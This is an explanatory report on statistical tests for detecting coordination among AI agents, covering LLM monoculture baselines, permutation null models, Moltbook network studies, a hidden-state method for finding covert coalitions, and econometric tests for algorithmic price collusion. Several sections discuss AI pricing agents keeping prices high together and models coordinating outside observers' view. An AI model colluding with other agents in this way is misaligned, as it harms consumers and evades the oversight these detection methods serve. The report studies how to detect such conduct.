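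The baseline depends on how the models are prompted and configured. Ballestero and colleagues told the models to think thoroughly only in the prompts with rewards. When they added that instruction to the version without a reward, agreement between copies fell from 57 to 45 per cent for the same 14 models. Agreement also fell when the models ran at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how random their answers are, and when each copy played a different human character. A baseline for pricing agents therefore has to use each seller's real configuration, since a vendor's default settings could make the agents look more alike than they are.

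Experimenters also have to run their tests while the models are still available. Two of the 16 models went out of service before Ballestero and colleagues had finished their follow-up experiments.

### Relating behaviour to what agents could see

If the agents are no longer available, the analyst can test whether their behaviour changed with what they could see. Behaviour that comes from a shared habit should stay the same whatever the agents could see, while copied behaviour should vary with it.

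De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia controlled for shared training with the German wiki in September 2026. They found 17 conventions for which agents used two competing forms, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of the test. They compared the form each agent chose on its first use with the forms already on the page.

| Kind of convention | Number | Example | Slope | Sum of the two floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
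| Names coined on the wiki | 2 | "R4" or "#4" | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Near-synonyms | 7 | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Typographic habits | 8 | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.86 | 0.28 |

The slope is how much the probability of writing a form rises as its share on the page goes from 0 to 1. A slope of 1 would mean copying in exact proportion. The floor is the probability of writing a form that doesn't appear on the page. An agent that saw only "#4" wrote "R4" 5 per cent of the time, and one that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 per cent of the time. De Marzo and colleagues interpret the floor as the model's own habit.

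For two forms A and B, where ρ is A's share of the uses on the page, their model is

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ,

where μ_A and μ_B are the floors. If the agents never copied, ρ would make no difference and the floors would add up to 1. The actual sums of 0.09 to 0.28 therefore suggest that copying accounts for most of the choices.

The slopes are less convincing because De Marzo and colleagues calculated each one from several conventions. Suppose agents never copy, but their shared training makes them write "CONFIRMED" 90 per cent of the time and put a comma in large numbers 10 per cent of the time. Pages will then contain mostly "CONFIRMED" and few commas, and so will each new agent's writing. With three earlier uses on each page, combining the two conventions gives a slope of about 0.84 without any copying. De Marzo and colleagues fitted the floors to each convention separately, which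 avoids this problem.

The floors could still be misleading for other reasons. Agents on the same page were usually working on the same task, and a statistics website that writes "1,234" could lead all of them to use commas. Some agents may also have been repeating themselves. The wiki had several times as many user names as test runs, so a run that returned to a page under a new name would look like a newcomer copying what it found. This would strengthen the measured effect, although De Marzo and colleagues say that renaming can only weaken it.

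The user names provide better evidence that agents copied. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether words such as "Scout" and "Helper" in a new name depended on the names other agents had recently used. In a joint regression, the latest 30 names had a coefficient of 0.83 and the 30 before them 0.19. The common words also changed within days, from "Watcher" on 17 June to "Scout" on 20 June. A fixed habit from training wouldn't produce such changes, though changes in the agents' tasks or prompts might.

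The log records what was on each page but not what the agents read, so exposure in these tests is inferred. An experiment could remove most of the doubt by showing the same model two versions of a page that differ only in whether earlier agents wrote "R4" or "#4".

Even if the agents had copied everything, they would have been following earlier agents rather than coordinating with them. Most agents were active for only a couple of hours, and an agent that had finished couldn't react to one that later copied it.

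### Comparing internal states

*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* proposes a test that requires access to the models' hidden states, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. The method estimates the mutual information between the hidden states of every pair of agents. It then looks for the split into two groups that minimizes the mutual information between them, relative to each group's total. If the average mutual information is much higher within groups than across them, the groups may be coalitions.

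The researchers trained twelve small networks in three groups of four and rewarded each agent for choosing the same action as the rest of its group. Each group also contained two pairs, whose members earned a bonus for matching each other. The method found all six pairs in all five training runs and separated the groups cleanly in four. When two agents swapped groups during training, the method detected the new groups in every run.

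The control was twelve agents that had learned to imitate fixed rules without any contact. Sorting these agents by their behaviour produced three perfect but false coalitions. When each agent received its own random inputs, the hidden states showed no such groups, and the mutual information within groups was only 1.01 times that across groups. When all agents received the same inputs, the false groups returned.

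The control is less informative than it seems. None of these networks can observe another, so once training ends, each hidden state depends only on that network's own input. If the inputs are independent, the hidden states must be independent too, whatever happened in training. The rewarded agents couldn't observe one another either, but part of their input was a target shared by the whole group. The description of the measurements suggests that they still received this target during the measurements. The coalitions the method found may therefore be groups of agents that received the same target.

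A better test would use agents that exchange messages. The experimenter would give each agent independent outside information and measure the agents' hidden states, once with messages delivered and once with messages blocked. If the hidden states had mutual information only when messages were delivered, that would be good evidence of a connection.

The study also applied the method to a language model, Qwen3-0.6B, but the "agents" were four names in a single prompt. When the prompt put Alice and Bob on one team but described Alice as working closely with Carol, the method grouped the names by team. Its groups therefore matched the stated teams, which might not be who was working together.

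Internal states are also the hardest evidence to get. A vendor can inspect its own model, and anyone can inspect a model with public weights, but a competitor or regulator with only a price log cannot inspect the model behind it.

### Is agreement without contact coordination?

Some people would say that ten copies of a model that all raise their prices are coordinating, even if separate runs show that they would all have done so anyway.

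The simplest argument against calling this agreement coordination is that no copy's action depends on another's. If one seller switched its copy off, the other nine would carry on as before. Two identical thermostats also respond the same way to cold weather without coordinating. Ballestero and colleagues call this kind of agreement primary monoculture, and the 58 per cent agreement between copies with no reason to match is an example.

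One counterargument is that agents can take each other into account without any contact. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people who need to meet but can't communicate often succeed by choosing an obvious place. Similarly, when language models were asked for any positive number, they chose 1 only 5.8 per cent of the time, but they chose it 78.8 per cent of the time when the prompt rewarded matching. Ballestero and colleagues call this strategic monoculture. Copies of a model that have a reason to keep prices high might settle on the same high price in this way.

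In the experiment, the models responded to a reward for matching, but there is little sign that copies used the fact that they were copies. Telling a model that the other player was identical to itself raised agreement by only 1.7 percentage points. Some models, however, did not agree more often when the prompt rewarded matching. Two copies of Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, agreed 89 per cent of the time without a reward and 79 per cent with one.

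If coordination means mutual adjustment, primary monoculture clearly doesn't count. Strategic monoculture is closer, but each copy responds only to what it expects the other to do, so it would give the same answer even if the other player didn't exist. Strategic monoculture becomes coordination if the copies follow a common plan, for example if the vendor designed the model to keep its customers' prices high together. Running the copies separately can't reveal such a plan, because each copy would carry it out even when alone. Evidence of a plan would have to come from the vendor's design documents or training objectives.

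An experimenter can at least distinguish the two kinds of monoculture by changing what the program is told about its rivals. In one set of runs, it would be told that rivals use the same software, and in another, that their prices never change. If the copies choose the same high price in both sets, they are probably following a habit. If they choose it only when told that rivals use the same software, the agreement is strategic.

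When two copies of an agent receive the same signals, reliably avoiding acting at the same time is better evidence of contact than always acting together. Identical programs with identical inputs and no randomness can't take different actions. Even with some randomness, copies that had a reason to differ gave the same answer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people.

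## Agents whose partners are assigned to them

Two agents that keep reacting to each other have been in contact, and among people contact is often a sign of intent, because people choose many of their ties. The girls in Moreno and Jennings's study, for example, picked their own dining partners. A person's degree is roughly the number of ties that person seeks or can keep up. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, connect the structure of human networks to limited attention and norms of reciprocity. If people had no preferences among possible partners, their ties would roughly resemble those generated by the configuration model, so the model is a fair baseline for testing whether they have such preferences.

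Software agents often cannot choose their partners. A petrol station's rivals are the stations nearby. A seller on an online marketplace competes with whoever lists the same product, an agent on a social site sees what the feed shows it, and an agent in a company's workflow gets messages from the agents its operator connected it to. In these cases, degree mostly measures exposure, meaning the other agents or actions an agent could observe or meet. Two agents that meet often may have had nobody else to meet, so who meets whom is not evidence of intent.

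### Ten towns of five sellers

Suppose the 50 sellers are spread over ten towns, five in each, and customers shop only in their own town. Each seller makes 20 responses, where a response is a price change soon after a rival's. A seller has four rivals, so ordinary local competition produces about 20/4 = 5 responses to each of them. If a degree-preserving shuffle can reassign a response to any of the other 49 sellers, the expected number of responses to each is 20/49, or about 0.41. The number from local competition is about twelve times as high, even though no seller favours one rival over another.

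Correcting for multiple testing doesn't help much. There are 2,450 ordered pairs, counting A's responses to B separately from B's responses to A. Under the unrestricted shuffle, six responses are enough for a pair to pass the Bonferroni threshold. If each seller picks which local rival to respond to at random, about 77 of the 200 ordered pairs within towns (38 per cent) will have six or more responses and be falsely identified as links.

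Measures of the whole network are misleading in the same way. The clustering coefficient is the share of cases in which two agents with a common partner are also linked to each other. If every seller is linked to each of its four rivals, clustering is 1, but it falls to about 0.05 when the links are rewired across all 50 sellers. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected there under the configuration model. With the towns as groups, it is 1 − 10 × (1/10)² = 0.9 in the real network and about zero after rewiring. An analyst who didn't know about the towns could easily mistake these results for evidence of ten cartels.

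Restricting the shuffle to possible pairs brings the expected number of responses back to 5, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the totals stay at 20, a seller that directs 10 of its 20 responses at one rival is then about three standard deviations above the expected number.

The restricted shuffle can change less, though. A town of five has 20 ordered pairs, each with its own response count. Fixing the number of responses each seller makes and receives leaves only 11 of those counts free to vary.

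| Sellers per town | Ordered pairs | Counts free to vary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |

With three sellers, the shuffle can only move responses from one direction round the circle (A to B, B to C, C to A) to the other. With one rival per town, it can't move any responses, so the p-value is always 1, as it was for the table of two petrol stations.

### Shuffling among possible pairs

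1. For each period, list which agents each agent could observe. The list should come from outside the activity log, for example from a map, a product catalogue, the platform's record of its feed or the workflow's settings.
2. Forbid every other pair.
3. Shuffle the responses among the remaining pairs, keeping the number each agent makes and receives. The program may again need the extra move that reverses triangles.
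4. Check how much the shuffled networks differ from the real one. If they hardly differ, the test can't find anything, and a high p-value is no sign of innocence.
5. Ask what each agent does when it is exposed to a rival's action, compared with what it does when it isn't.

The last step matters most because the 20 "responses" may be coincidences. Suppose seller A changes its price in 100 of 1,000 hours, and a rival changed its price just before 200 of those hours. Even if A ignores its rivals, about 100 × 200/1,000 = 20 of its changes will fall in those 200 hours. If 40 did, A would have changed its price in 20 per cent of the hours after a rival's change and 7.5 per cent of the others. A count of 40 is more than five standard deviations above the expected 20, which is good evidence of a connection, though a shared cost change could also explain it.

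The exception is repricing software that lets a merchant choose which rivals to track. If two merchants choose to track only each other, that choice may itself be what the investigator is looking for, and a list of possible pairs based on those settings would hide it. The list should instead include every rival each merchant could have tracked.

### When a platform draws the partners at random

Random assignment gives the best null model available, because the analyst knows how the pairs were formed. The analyst repeatedly draws new partners by the platform's own rule and compares the real result with the results under those draws. If the rule makes some pairings more likely than others, the new draws must use the same probabilities.

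Experiments on language models already use such rules. In *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents debate whether everyone should state a confidence level and give numbered reasons in technical discussions. Each agent had a character, wrote a reply in each of eight rounds, and reported its support for the norm on a scale from 0 to 100. In one condition, the experimenters randomly re-paired the agents every round.

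An analyst could use this design to test whether partners influence each other. The null hypothesis is that an agent's score after a round doesn't depend on whom it met. The statistic could be the correlation between each agent's change in score and its partner's score before the round. If the null is true, every change would have been the same under any other pairing, so the analyst can redraw the pairs and recalculate the correlation without running the models again. Eight agents can pair up in 105 ways, so one round can't give a p-value below about 0.01, but eight rounds together allow far smaller ones.

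Redrawing the pairs also avoids a bias. An agent can't be its own partner, so an agent with an unusually high score will on average meet a partner with a lower one. With eight agents, the expected correlation between partners' earlier scores is −1/7. High scores also tend to fall in the next round and low ones to rise. If the correlation between an agent's earlier score and its change is −0.7, the expected correlation between its change and its partner's earlier score is 0.7/7 = 0.1 without any influence. A researcher who compared the real correlation with zero would mistake this for evidence of persuasion. The redrawn pairs contain the same bias, so comparing the real correlation with theirs accounts for it.

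Random pairing removes the problem that Ian and Joey posed, since similar agents are no more likely to meet than dissimilar ones, but partners can still share inputs that arrive after the pairing. If each pair discusses its own topic, for example, the topic may move both agents' scores in the same direction. The test therefore uses the partner's score from before the round.

Statisticians call it interference when what happens to one participant affects another's outcome. The test above detects influence between partners, but an analyst may also want to know whether agents react to threads they aren't in. Redrawing all the pairs would no longer be valid, because a new partner could change an agent's reply. The analyst can instead choose some agents to study, use only the draws that leave those agents with the same partners, and test whether their replies vary with the pairings elsewhere.

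Lu and colleagues emphasize the shape of the network instead. They measured how equally the members of each discussion group took part in the network as a whole, on a scale from 0 to 1. For all 22 language models they tested, the score was exactly 0 for random pairs and close to 1 for random groups of three or five. But the share of agents that ended up supporting the norm ranged from almost none to almost all across the models. They call this combination their central evidence that network structure doesn't depend on the model.

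But the experimenters chose the groups, so the structure could hardly have depended on the model. The formula requires at least three members, so the score of 0 isn't a measurement. The same paper gives the score as not applicable for a set of company emails in which every conversation had two participants. The models differed only in what the agents did, so the experiment shows how little a network can reveal about agents that didn't choose their partners.

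### What animal researchers learned

Animals pose a similar problem because they meet whoever lives nearby. Researchers who study animal networks have two main ways to shuffle. In a datastream permutation, they shuffle the raw observations of which animals were together, then build a network from the result. In a node permutation, they build the network first, then shuffle names or traits among the animals in it, as in the burbil example.

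*A guide to null models for animal social network analysis* (Farine, 2017) argued for shuffling the raw observations. In simulated data with a known observation bias, this consistently accounted for the bias and could reduce both false alarms and missed effects. Researchers can also restrict the shuffle to animals that could have met. *Aerial drone observations identified a multilevel society in feral horses* allowed swaps only within the same sampling period and zone. *A protocol for assessing bias and robustness of social network metrics* instead shuffled the dates of each animal's daily tracks, so every animal kept its home range but met different neighbours.

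A datastream permutation tests whether the animals mix at random, but researchers often want to know something else, such as whether older animals have stronger ties. According to the horse study, Weiss and colleagues objected in 2021 that if the real society isn't random, shuffling makes the animals too similar, so ordinary differences between them look significant.

The same thing could happen to an analyst asking whether one vendor's customers have stronger ties to their rivals than other sellers do. Suppose 25 of the 50 sellers use the vendor, the vendor has no effect on tie strength, and tie strength has a standard deviation of 10 across sellers for other reasons. Shuffling the raw log cuts this standard deviation to 4. By chance, the average tie strengths of the two groups will typically differ by about 2.8 in the real data but about 1.1 in the shuffled data. A test that uses the shuffled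 data and has a nominal 5 per cent error rate would therefore raise a false alarm about 43 per cent of the time.

Farine and Carter (2021), in *Permutation tests for hypothesis testing with animal social network data*, explain that datastream permutations can control for location and sampling only when the null hypothesis is a random society, whereas node permutations allow for a structured society but only when location and sampling haven't shaped the network. They suggest using datastream permutations to correct each tie for what location and sampling would produce, then applying node permutations to the corrected network. This is sensible, but it doesn't solve every problem. Hart, Weiss and colleagues (2022), in *Common permutation methods in animal social network analysis*, found that common permutation methods, including node permutations, do not control for the fact that animals in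 a network are not independent of one another.

The quadratic assignment procedure applies node permutation to pairs. *Assessing information-sharing networks within small-scale fisheries and the implications for conservation interventions* mentions it among the established tests for network data. An analyst would start with two tables that have the same sellers as rows and columns. One contains the number of responses between each pair of sellers, and the other has a 1 if the pair shares a vendor. The analyst would calculate the correlation between the tables, shuffle the sellers' names on the vendor table, moving each seller's row and column together, and then calculate the correlation again. The shuffle preserves all the structure within each table and breaks only the connection between them.

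An unrestricted shuffle would still give false alarms if vendors tend to serve whole towns, because sellers in the same town would both share a vendor and respond to each other. The shuffle should therefore move vendor names only within towns. Suppose each of the ten towns has exactly one pair that shares a vendor. If the vendor makes no difference, that pair has a 1 in 10 chance of being the town's most responsive pair. If it is the most responsive in four of the ten towns, the p-value is about 0.013. This result would link sharing a vendor to responsiveness, but shared training could explain the link as well as coordination could.

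*Social network position predicts male mating success in a small passerine* swapped birds' network positions first across the whole population and then only within locations, to partly separate social preferences from decisions about where to live. An animal's location may be a social choice, but a pricing program doesn't choose its town, so the case for holding location fixed is stronger for pricing programs.

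Researchers who lack data on exposure sometimes infer it from the contacts. *High-resolution tracking of hyrax social interactions highlights nighttime drivers of animal sociality* had no direct record of which areas the animals used, so it applied a community-detection algorithm to the contact network and shuffled encounters within the resulting groups. This is risky for a coordination test because agents that seek each other out will end up in the same group, and the null model will treat their preference as exposure.

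### The Moltbook network

Hou and Ji applied degree-preserving rewiring to Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. They collected the posts available on 2 February 2026 and drew an arrow from each commenter to whoever wrote the comment or post being answered. The network had 17,417 agents and 161,320 arrows. They then rewired it many times, keeping the number of arrows into and out of each agent the same.

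Clustering and modularity were higher in the real network than in the rewired ones, while the share of agents in the largest connected component was about the same. Highly connected agents also exchanged replies with poorly connected ones more than in the rewired networks, and the communities were more equal in size. Hou and Ji correctly conclude that the network has a structure that activity alone doesn't explain. But comparison with the null model can't support their claim that AI-agent societies have "fundamentally different internal organizing principles" from human ones. The ten-town market also has high clustering and modularity, and its sellers have no organising principle beyond responding to whoever is nearby.

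There is good evidence that Moltbook's feed determined many of the pairings between agents. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) classified 67,836 first contacts between agents and found that 85.9 per cent were comments on posts with fewer than 10 upvotes, which Li takes to be new posts that the agents found in their feed. Only 0.8 per cent came through a mention of another agent's name. Li inferred how agents found the posts from upvotes, without a record of what each agent saw, so some may have found them another way. Still, few agents seem to have sought out particular partners.

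Degree on Moltbook also depended on the site's instructions. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) shows from archived instruction files that, from early February, agents were to check in every 30 minutes and work through a list of steps. When the site limited what new agents could do on their first day, their average first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. The limit probably explains only part of this fall, since the previous week included a burst of 2.2 million comments in one day. When a new version of the file added an instruction not to post "just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by 48 per cent.

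The files may have influenced which community the agents joined. Every posting example in the archived files used "general", and 63.4 per cent of posts went there. The agents will gather in "general" far more than expected by chance under any null model that lets them choose freely among thousands of communities.

Human prompts also had an influence, though its size is unclear. Li classified 54.8 per cent of agents with at least five posts as human-influenced because they posted at irregular intervals, whereas an agent on a fixed schedule should post regularly. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still running, many of which acted less than a minute apart, and took it as a sign of automated bursts. Both results can be right, because Li looked only at posts and Zerhoudi and colleagues looked at all actions, but irregular timing alone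 is weak evidence of human influence. Hou and Ji say that human-written prompts and the platform's design may explain some of the patterns they found.

### High clustering and missing triads

Hou and Ji also counted triads, the possible patterns of arrows among three agents. Compared with rewired networks, Moltbook had more triads with no arrows and fewer of nearly every other kind. This seems at first to contradict the high clustering, which depends on triangles.

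Part of the contradiction disappears because packing links into triangles raises clustering but reduces the number of connected triads. In the ten-town market, each of the 50 sellers has four partners, and so six pairs of partners, which makes 300 cases in which two agents share a partner. All of these cases fall in triangles, and each triangle accounts for three of them, so the market has 100 connected triads. After rewiring, there are only four or five triangles, and the remaining 286 or so cases are open triads, in which only two of the three agents' possible links exist. The rewired market therefore has about 290 connected triads.

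This doesn't explain why triangles themselves would be scarcer, as Hou and Ji report for most kinds. The kinds of triad that contain arrows also can't all be scarcer in the full network. Each arrow belongs to 17,415 triads, one for each agent it doesn't connect, and rewiring keeps the number of arrows the same. So if some of these kinds are scarcer, others must be more common.

The most likely explanation is that Hou and Ji measured clustering on the whole network but counted triads among 5,000 randomly chosen agents. Such a sample contains about 8 per cent of the pairs and therefore about 13,300 arrows on average, but the number depends heavily on how many of the busiest agents it includes. If the real sample had fewer arrows than the rewired ones, almost every kind of connected triad would look scarce. Repeating the count with several samples and reporting the number of arrows in each would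 show whether this happened. Until then, the clustering result is safer to rely on than the triad result.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* found that triads in which one agent comments on two others and gets no reply were more common on Moltbook than on Reddit, while most other connected kinds were less common. This does not conflict with Hou and Ji, because the paper compared Moltbook with Reddit, not with a rewired Moltbook. It also left out triads with unconnected agents and compared each remaining kind as a share of the total, so a rise in one kind lowers the combined share of the rest.

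Whether clustering is high depends on how it is measured. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, Holtz (2026) measured it in two ways for the site's first three and a half days. The global coefficient, the kind used for the ten towns, was 0.043. The mean local coefficient, which is the average of each agent's own clustering coefficient, was 0.470.

Average local clustering and the global coefficient can differ widely. For example, one popular agent might have links to 100 others, which form 50 linked pairs. Each of the 100 has two partners, who are linked to each other, so its local clustering is 1 and the average over all the agents is 0.99. But when two agents share a partner, it is nearly always the popular agent, and most of its partners are not linked to each other, so the global coefficient is only 0.03. Hou and Ji call their measure an average but give the global formula. They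 took the figures for human networks from earlier publications, so a reader should check that those use the same definition before concluding that Moltbook is unusually clustered.

### How often agents return a comment

Reciprocity is the share of arrows that have a matching arrow in the other direction. Its reported values differ by a factor of nearly 20 across the Moltbook studies.

| Study | Period from launch | What counts as an arrow | Reciprocity |
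|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 3.5 days | Reply to another agent's post or comment | 19.7% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 40 days | Interaction with another agent | 3.3% |
| Li | 14 days | Comment on another agent's post | 1.09% |
| Price and colleagues | 12 days | Top-level comment on another agent's post | 1.0% |

How each study defines a mutual tie probably accounts for much of the difference. If B comments on A's post and A replies underneath, Holtz counts a mutual exchange. Li counts only B's comment, so the tie stays one-way until A comments on one of B's posts. Price and colleagues also could access at most 100 comments per post, and warn that this may have removed mutual ties from the busiest posts.

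Li describes the share of arrows that are returned, 1.09 per cent, as 23 times lower than in typical human networks, but it is about 80 times what random mixing would produce. Only 0.0133 per cent of the possible arrows in Li's network exist, so if arrows fell at random, about 0.0133 per cent of them would be returned. A fairer null model would also keep each agent's number of incoming and outgoing arrows and allow for agents that never comment. In the data for *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, only 45,507 of 183,565 active accounts had ever written a comment, so the other three-quarters could not have returned one.

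Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of authors never commented in their own threads. The agents' instructions may be part of the reason, because until about 1 March the list of steps didn't tell them to check their own posts for replies. But in the four days of data after the site added that step, authors took part in their threads no more often than before. Either the agents needed longer to change their behaviour, or the missing step wasn't the main reason they didn't comment.

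### Null models for a feed

Lu and colleagues also tested Moltbook, treating each discussion thread as a group. Their null model is meant to hold fixed the number of groups each agent belongs to and the size of every group. They report that average group size was 135 standard deviations above the null, and inequality in the number of groups per agent was 130 above it. Neither could differ from the null if the model worked as intended. One possible cause is that the shuffle put some agents in the same group twice and the duplicates were then deleted, the same error that reduced the sellers' activity under label permutation. The other results from this null model are unreliable until someone fixes it. Calculating a statistic that the shuffle should hold fixed is an easy way to catch such errors.

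Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the feed's effects from the agents' without data from a second platform that works differently. They are therefore premature in claiming elsewhere that the network's shape comes from the platform's design and not from the agents' limitations.

A record of the feed would help more than further rewiring. For *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) repeatedly saved what Moltbook's feeds were showing, along with 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments from 30 days. The snapshots are incomplete, and they show what was on display, not what any agent read. The German wiki's log had the same problem. Still, the snapshots let an analyst rule out many posts that an agent was unlikely to have seen.

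Mukherjee and colleagues define coordination as several agents acting on the same post within minutes. They found that coordinated posts had about six times as many early interactions as similar posts. The comparison is partly circular, because a post needs several early interactions to count as coordinated. Mukherjee and colleagues say that coordination in their sense needn't be malicious and that their labels are not ground truth.

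The feed alone could produce many of these episodes. Suppose ten agents check in within the same five minutes, and each comments on one of the 25 posts on the front page, chosen at random. The expected number of pairs that pick the same post is 45/25 = 1.8, and the chance that at least three agents pick the same post is about 15 per cent. Under a null model that lets each comment fall on any of the 57,465 posts, the expected number of pairs is 0.0008, which is over 2,000 times lower. The right null model for these ten agents shuffles their comments among the 25 posts they could see, and gives more weight to the posts at the top if agents tend to read those first.

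## Following up a positive result among pricing algorithms

Suppose a test with a suitable null model flags ten sellers because they change their prices in the same hours more often than their activity, their shared inputs and the rivals they could observe would explain. The ten are probably connected in some way, but honest competitors are also connected when, for example, one petrol station cuts its price in reply to a cut across the road, and drivers pay less. The next step is to find out whether the connection keeps prices high, which requires more data than a table showing only when sellers acted.

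An investigator can look at public prices, records of who bought which software, the sellers' own data, and finally the programs themselves. It makes sense to begin with public prices because collecting them requires no cooperation from the sellers.

### Prices after allowing for costs and demand

The investigator can account for shared inputs by predicting each seller's price from costs, demand and local conditions, subtracting the prediction from the actual price, and testing whether the differences are correlated across sellers.

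Bajari and Ye developed this test in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (2003) for sealed-bid auctions of public construction contracts. If firms compete, their bids should be conditionally independent, meaning independent after controlling for the cost information that all the firms can see. They also test exchangeability, which means that a firm's bid should depend on costs and not on who its rivals are. A cartel may violate conditional independence by submitting "phantom" bids that make an auction look competitive, and it may violate exchangeability if its members bid less aggressively against each other.

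Bajari and Ye applied both tests to firms that bid for road-surfacing contracts in the American Midwest. Most pairs of firms passed, but two pairs, involving three firms, failed at least one test. The owners of all three firms had previously been sanctioned for bid rigging. When Bajari and Ye added two industry experts' views on plausible profit margins, however, they found that the probability of competition was close to 1. Collusion would have implied much larger margins than the experts thought realistic. But both experts ran businesses in the industry and may have had reasons to understate its margins.

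Unlike a bidder in a sealed-bid auction, a pricing program can often see its rivals' latest prices before setting its own. The test's prediction therefore needs to include rivals' earlier prices. Otherwise, two competitors that react to each other will have correlated remainders. Missing cost data can also produce a correlation. If an unrecorded delivery charge accounts for 10 per cent of the remaining variation in each of two sellers' prices, their remainders will have a correlation of 0.10. With 1,000 independent hourly observations, any correlation above about 0.06 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

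Testing for dependence is still worthwhile because sellers' prices can be dependent even when each seller's price level looks competitive, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*. But zero correlation may be the wrong benchmark. In 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, they found that honest pairs of bidders were so correlated that a test would need a threshold of at least 0.50 to keep its false-alarm rate at 5 per cent.

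The tests can also miss most of the colluding pairs in a cartel. Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, applied them to a known cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino. From 1999 to 2005, every road-building firm there took part, and they rigged every contract. The independence test failed to flag 89 per cent of the pairs, and the exchangeability test failed to flag 68 per cent. One possible reason is that the cartel allocated contracts partly by spare capacity and distance from the site, which would have affected competitive bids too.

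The independence test did better when Imhof used only contracts that one of the two firms had won, with 69 per cent of the pairs failing it. But this selection can create a correlation by itself, because one of the two bids is always the lowest. With five equally matched honest firms and normally distributed bids, the correlation would be about −0.35. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the selection rather than the cartel.

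### Who adopted the software

Records of who bought pricing software, and when, can help show whether the software raised prices. Such software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad and colleagues found that in markets with two stations, profit margins rose only if both adopted it. An earlier version of the study put the rise at 28 per cent. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor, so better demand forecasting is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

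A station may adopt pricing software for reasons that also affect its margin. The study therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters to predict adoption by its stations, since a headquarters decision is less likely to reflect conditions in one local market. This gives stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't show whether the two owners agreed to adopt the software or whether the programs learned on their own to keep prices high.

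Harrington (2024), in *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing*, proposes a test for whether decisions to adopt a pricing program were coordinated. In the model, a vendor offers the same program to many competing firms. The program's legitimate advantage is that it adjusts prices to changes in demand, which the firms can't do themselves.

If each firm decides independently, it will pay at most its profit with the vendor's program minus its profit without it. Building in a high average price raises the profit of firms with the program, but it raises the profit of a firm without it even more, because that firm can undercut the others. Firms would therefore pay less for the program. The vendor does best by keeping the average price at the competitive level and making prices respond more strongly to demand.

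If the firms have agreed to adopt the program together, each compares its profit with what it would earn if nobody adopted. The vendor can then charge the most for the program by maximising the adopters' joint profit, as a cartel manager would. As more firms join, fewer outsiders can undercut them, so the adopters' most profitable price rises.

For example, suppose each unit costs $2 and a firm sells, on average, 11 units minus twice its own price plus its rivals' average price. Harrington's formulas give these average prices:

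| Share of firms that adopt | Adopters, coordinated | Non-adopters, coordinated | All firms, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $5.22 | $5.02 | $5.00 |
| 50% | $5.51 | $5.07 | $5.00 |
| 75% | $5.92 | $5.18 | $5.00 |
| 100% | $6.50 | – | $5.00 |

An investigator can compare markets or periods to check whether the average price charged by adopters of pricing algorithms rises with the share of firms that adopt them. The sample should include a representative mix of busy and quiet periods. Adopters' prices respond more strongly to demand when adoption is high, so a sample of only busy periods would show a rise even if the firms had no agreement. The comparison could also be biased if the firms that adopt first have unusually high or low costs.

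The result depends on a particular picture of the vendor, who knows how many firms will adopt and designs the program to maximise what they will pay. Programs that keep learning after the sale might push prices up as adoption spreads, even if every firm decided alone. Harrington treats the German petrol study as a proof of concept, but also notes that the test doesn't apply to markets with two firms, because coordinated adoption there always means that both adopt. The relevant evidence is from markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted. (Harrington discloses that, after starting the study, a defendant in a case about hotel-pricing software retained him.)

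Adoption dates also help interpret the original overlap test. If two sellers' excess overlap appears only after both have adopted pricing algorithms, a long-standing habit or shared supplier is a less likely explanation.

### Regret in a seller's own data

An auditor with access to a seller's records can check whether its prices made sense given what its rivals were charging. Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed such an audit in 2024, based on regret, which is the extra profit the seller would have earned by charging something else. The auditor takes every occasion when the seller charged a particular price and checks whether a different price would have earned more then. The auditor repeats this for every price the seller used and adds up the gains to get the total regret, which is consistent with competition if it is low.

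Many studies of pricing algorithms simulate a market in which two sellers each have a cost of $1 per unit and the competitive price is $1.47. If both charge $1.80, each earns about 32.7 cents per potential customer. Either could have earned about 36.4 cents by charging $1.61 while the other stayed at $1.80, so each one's regret is 3.7 cents. If both charge the competitive price, regret is zero. A colluding seller passes up the extra profit because undercutting would bring retaliation later.

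The audit needs no information about how the rivals' programs work, but it does need an estimate of sales at prices the seller didn't charge. The records of a seller that always charged $1.80 contain little evidence about sales at $1.61. A badly designed or outdated program can also have high regret, so the audit can show that a seller's prices were poor short-term replies to its rivals, but not why.

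### Testing how the programs respond

An auditor with copies of the programs can test how they respond to situations that never occurred in the market. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* describes a method in which the auditor stops the programs from learning, enters every possible pair of current prices, and records the prices the programs set next.

Two sellers with three possible prices each can form nine price pairs. In a competitive example, all nine lead straight to both sellers charging the low price. In a collusive example, both sellers normally charge the high price, but after one undercuts, both charge the low price for a period before returning to the high one. The low-price period is the punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable.

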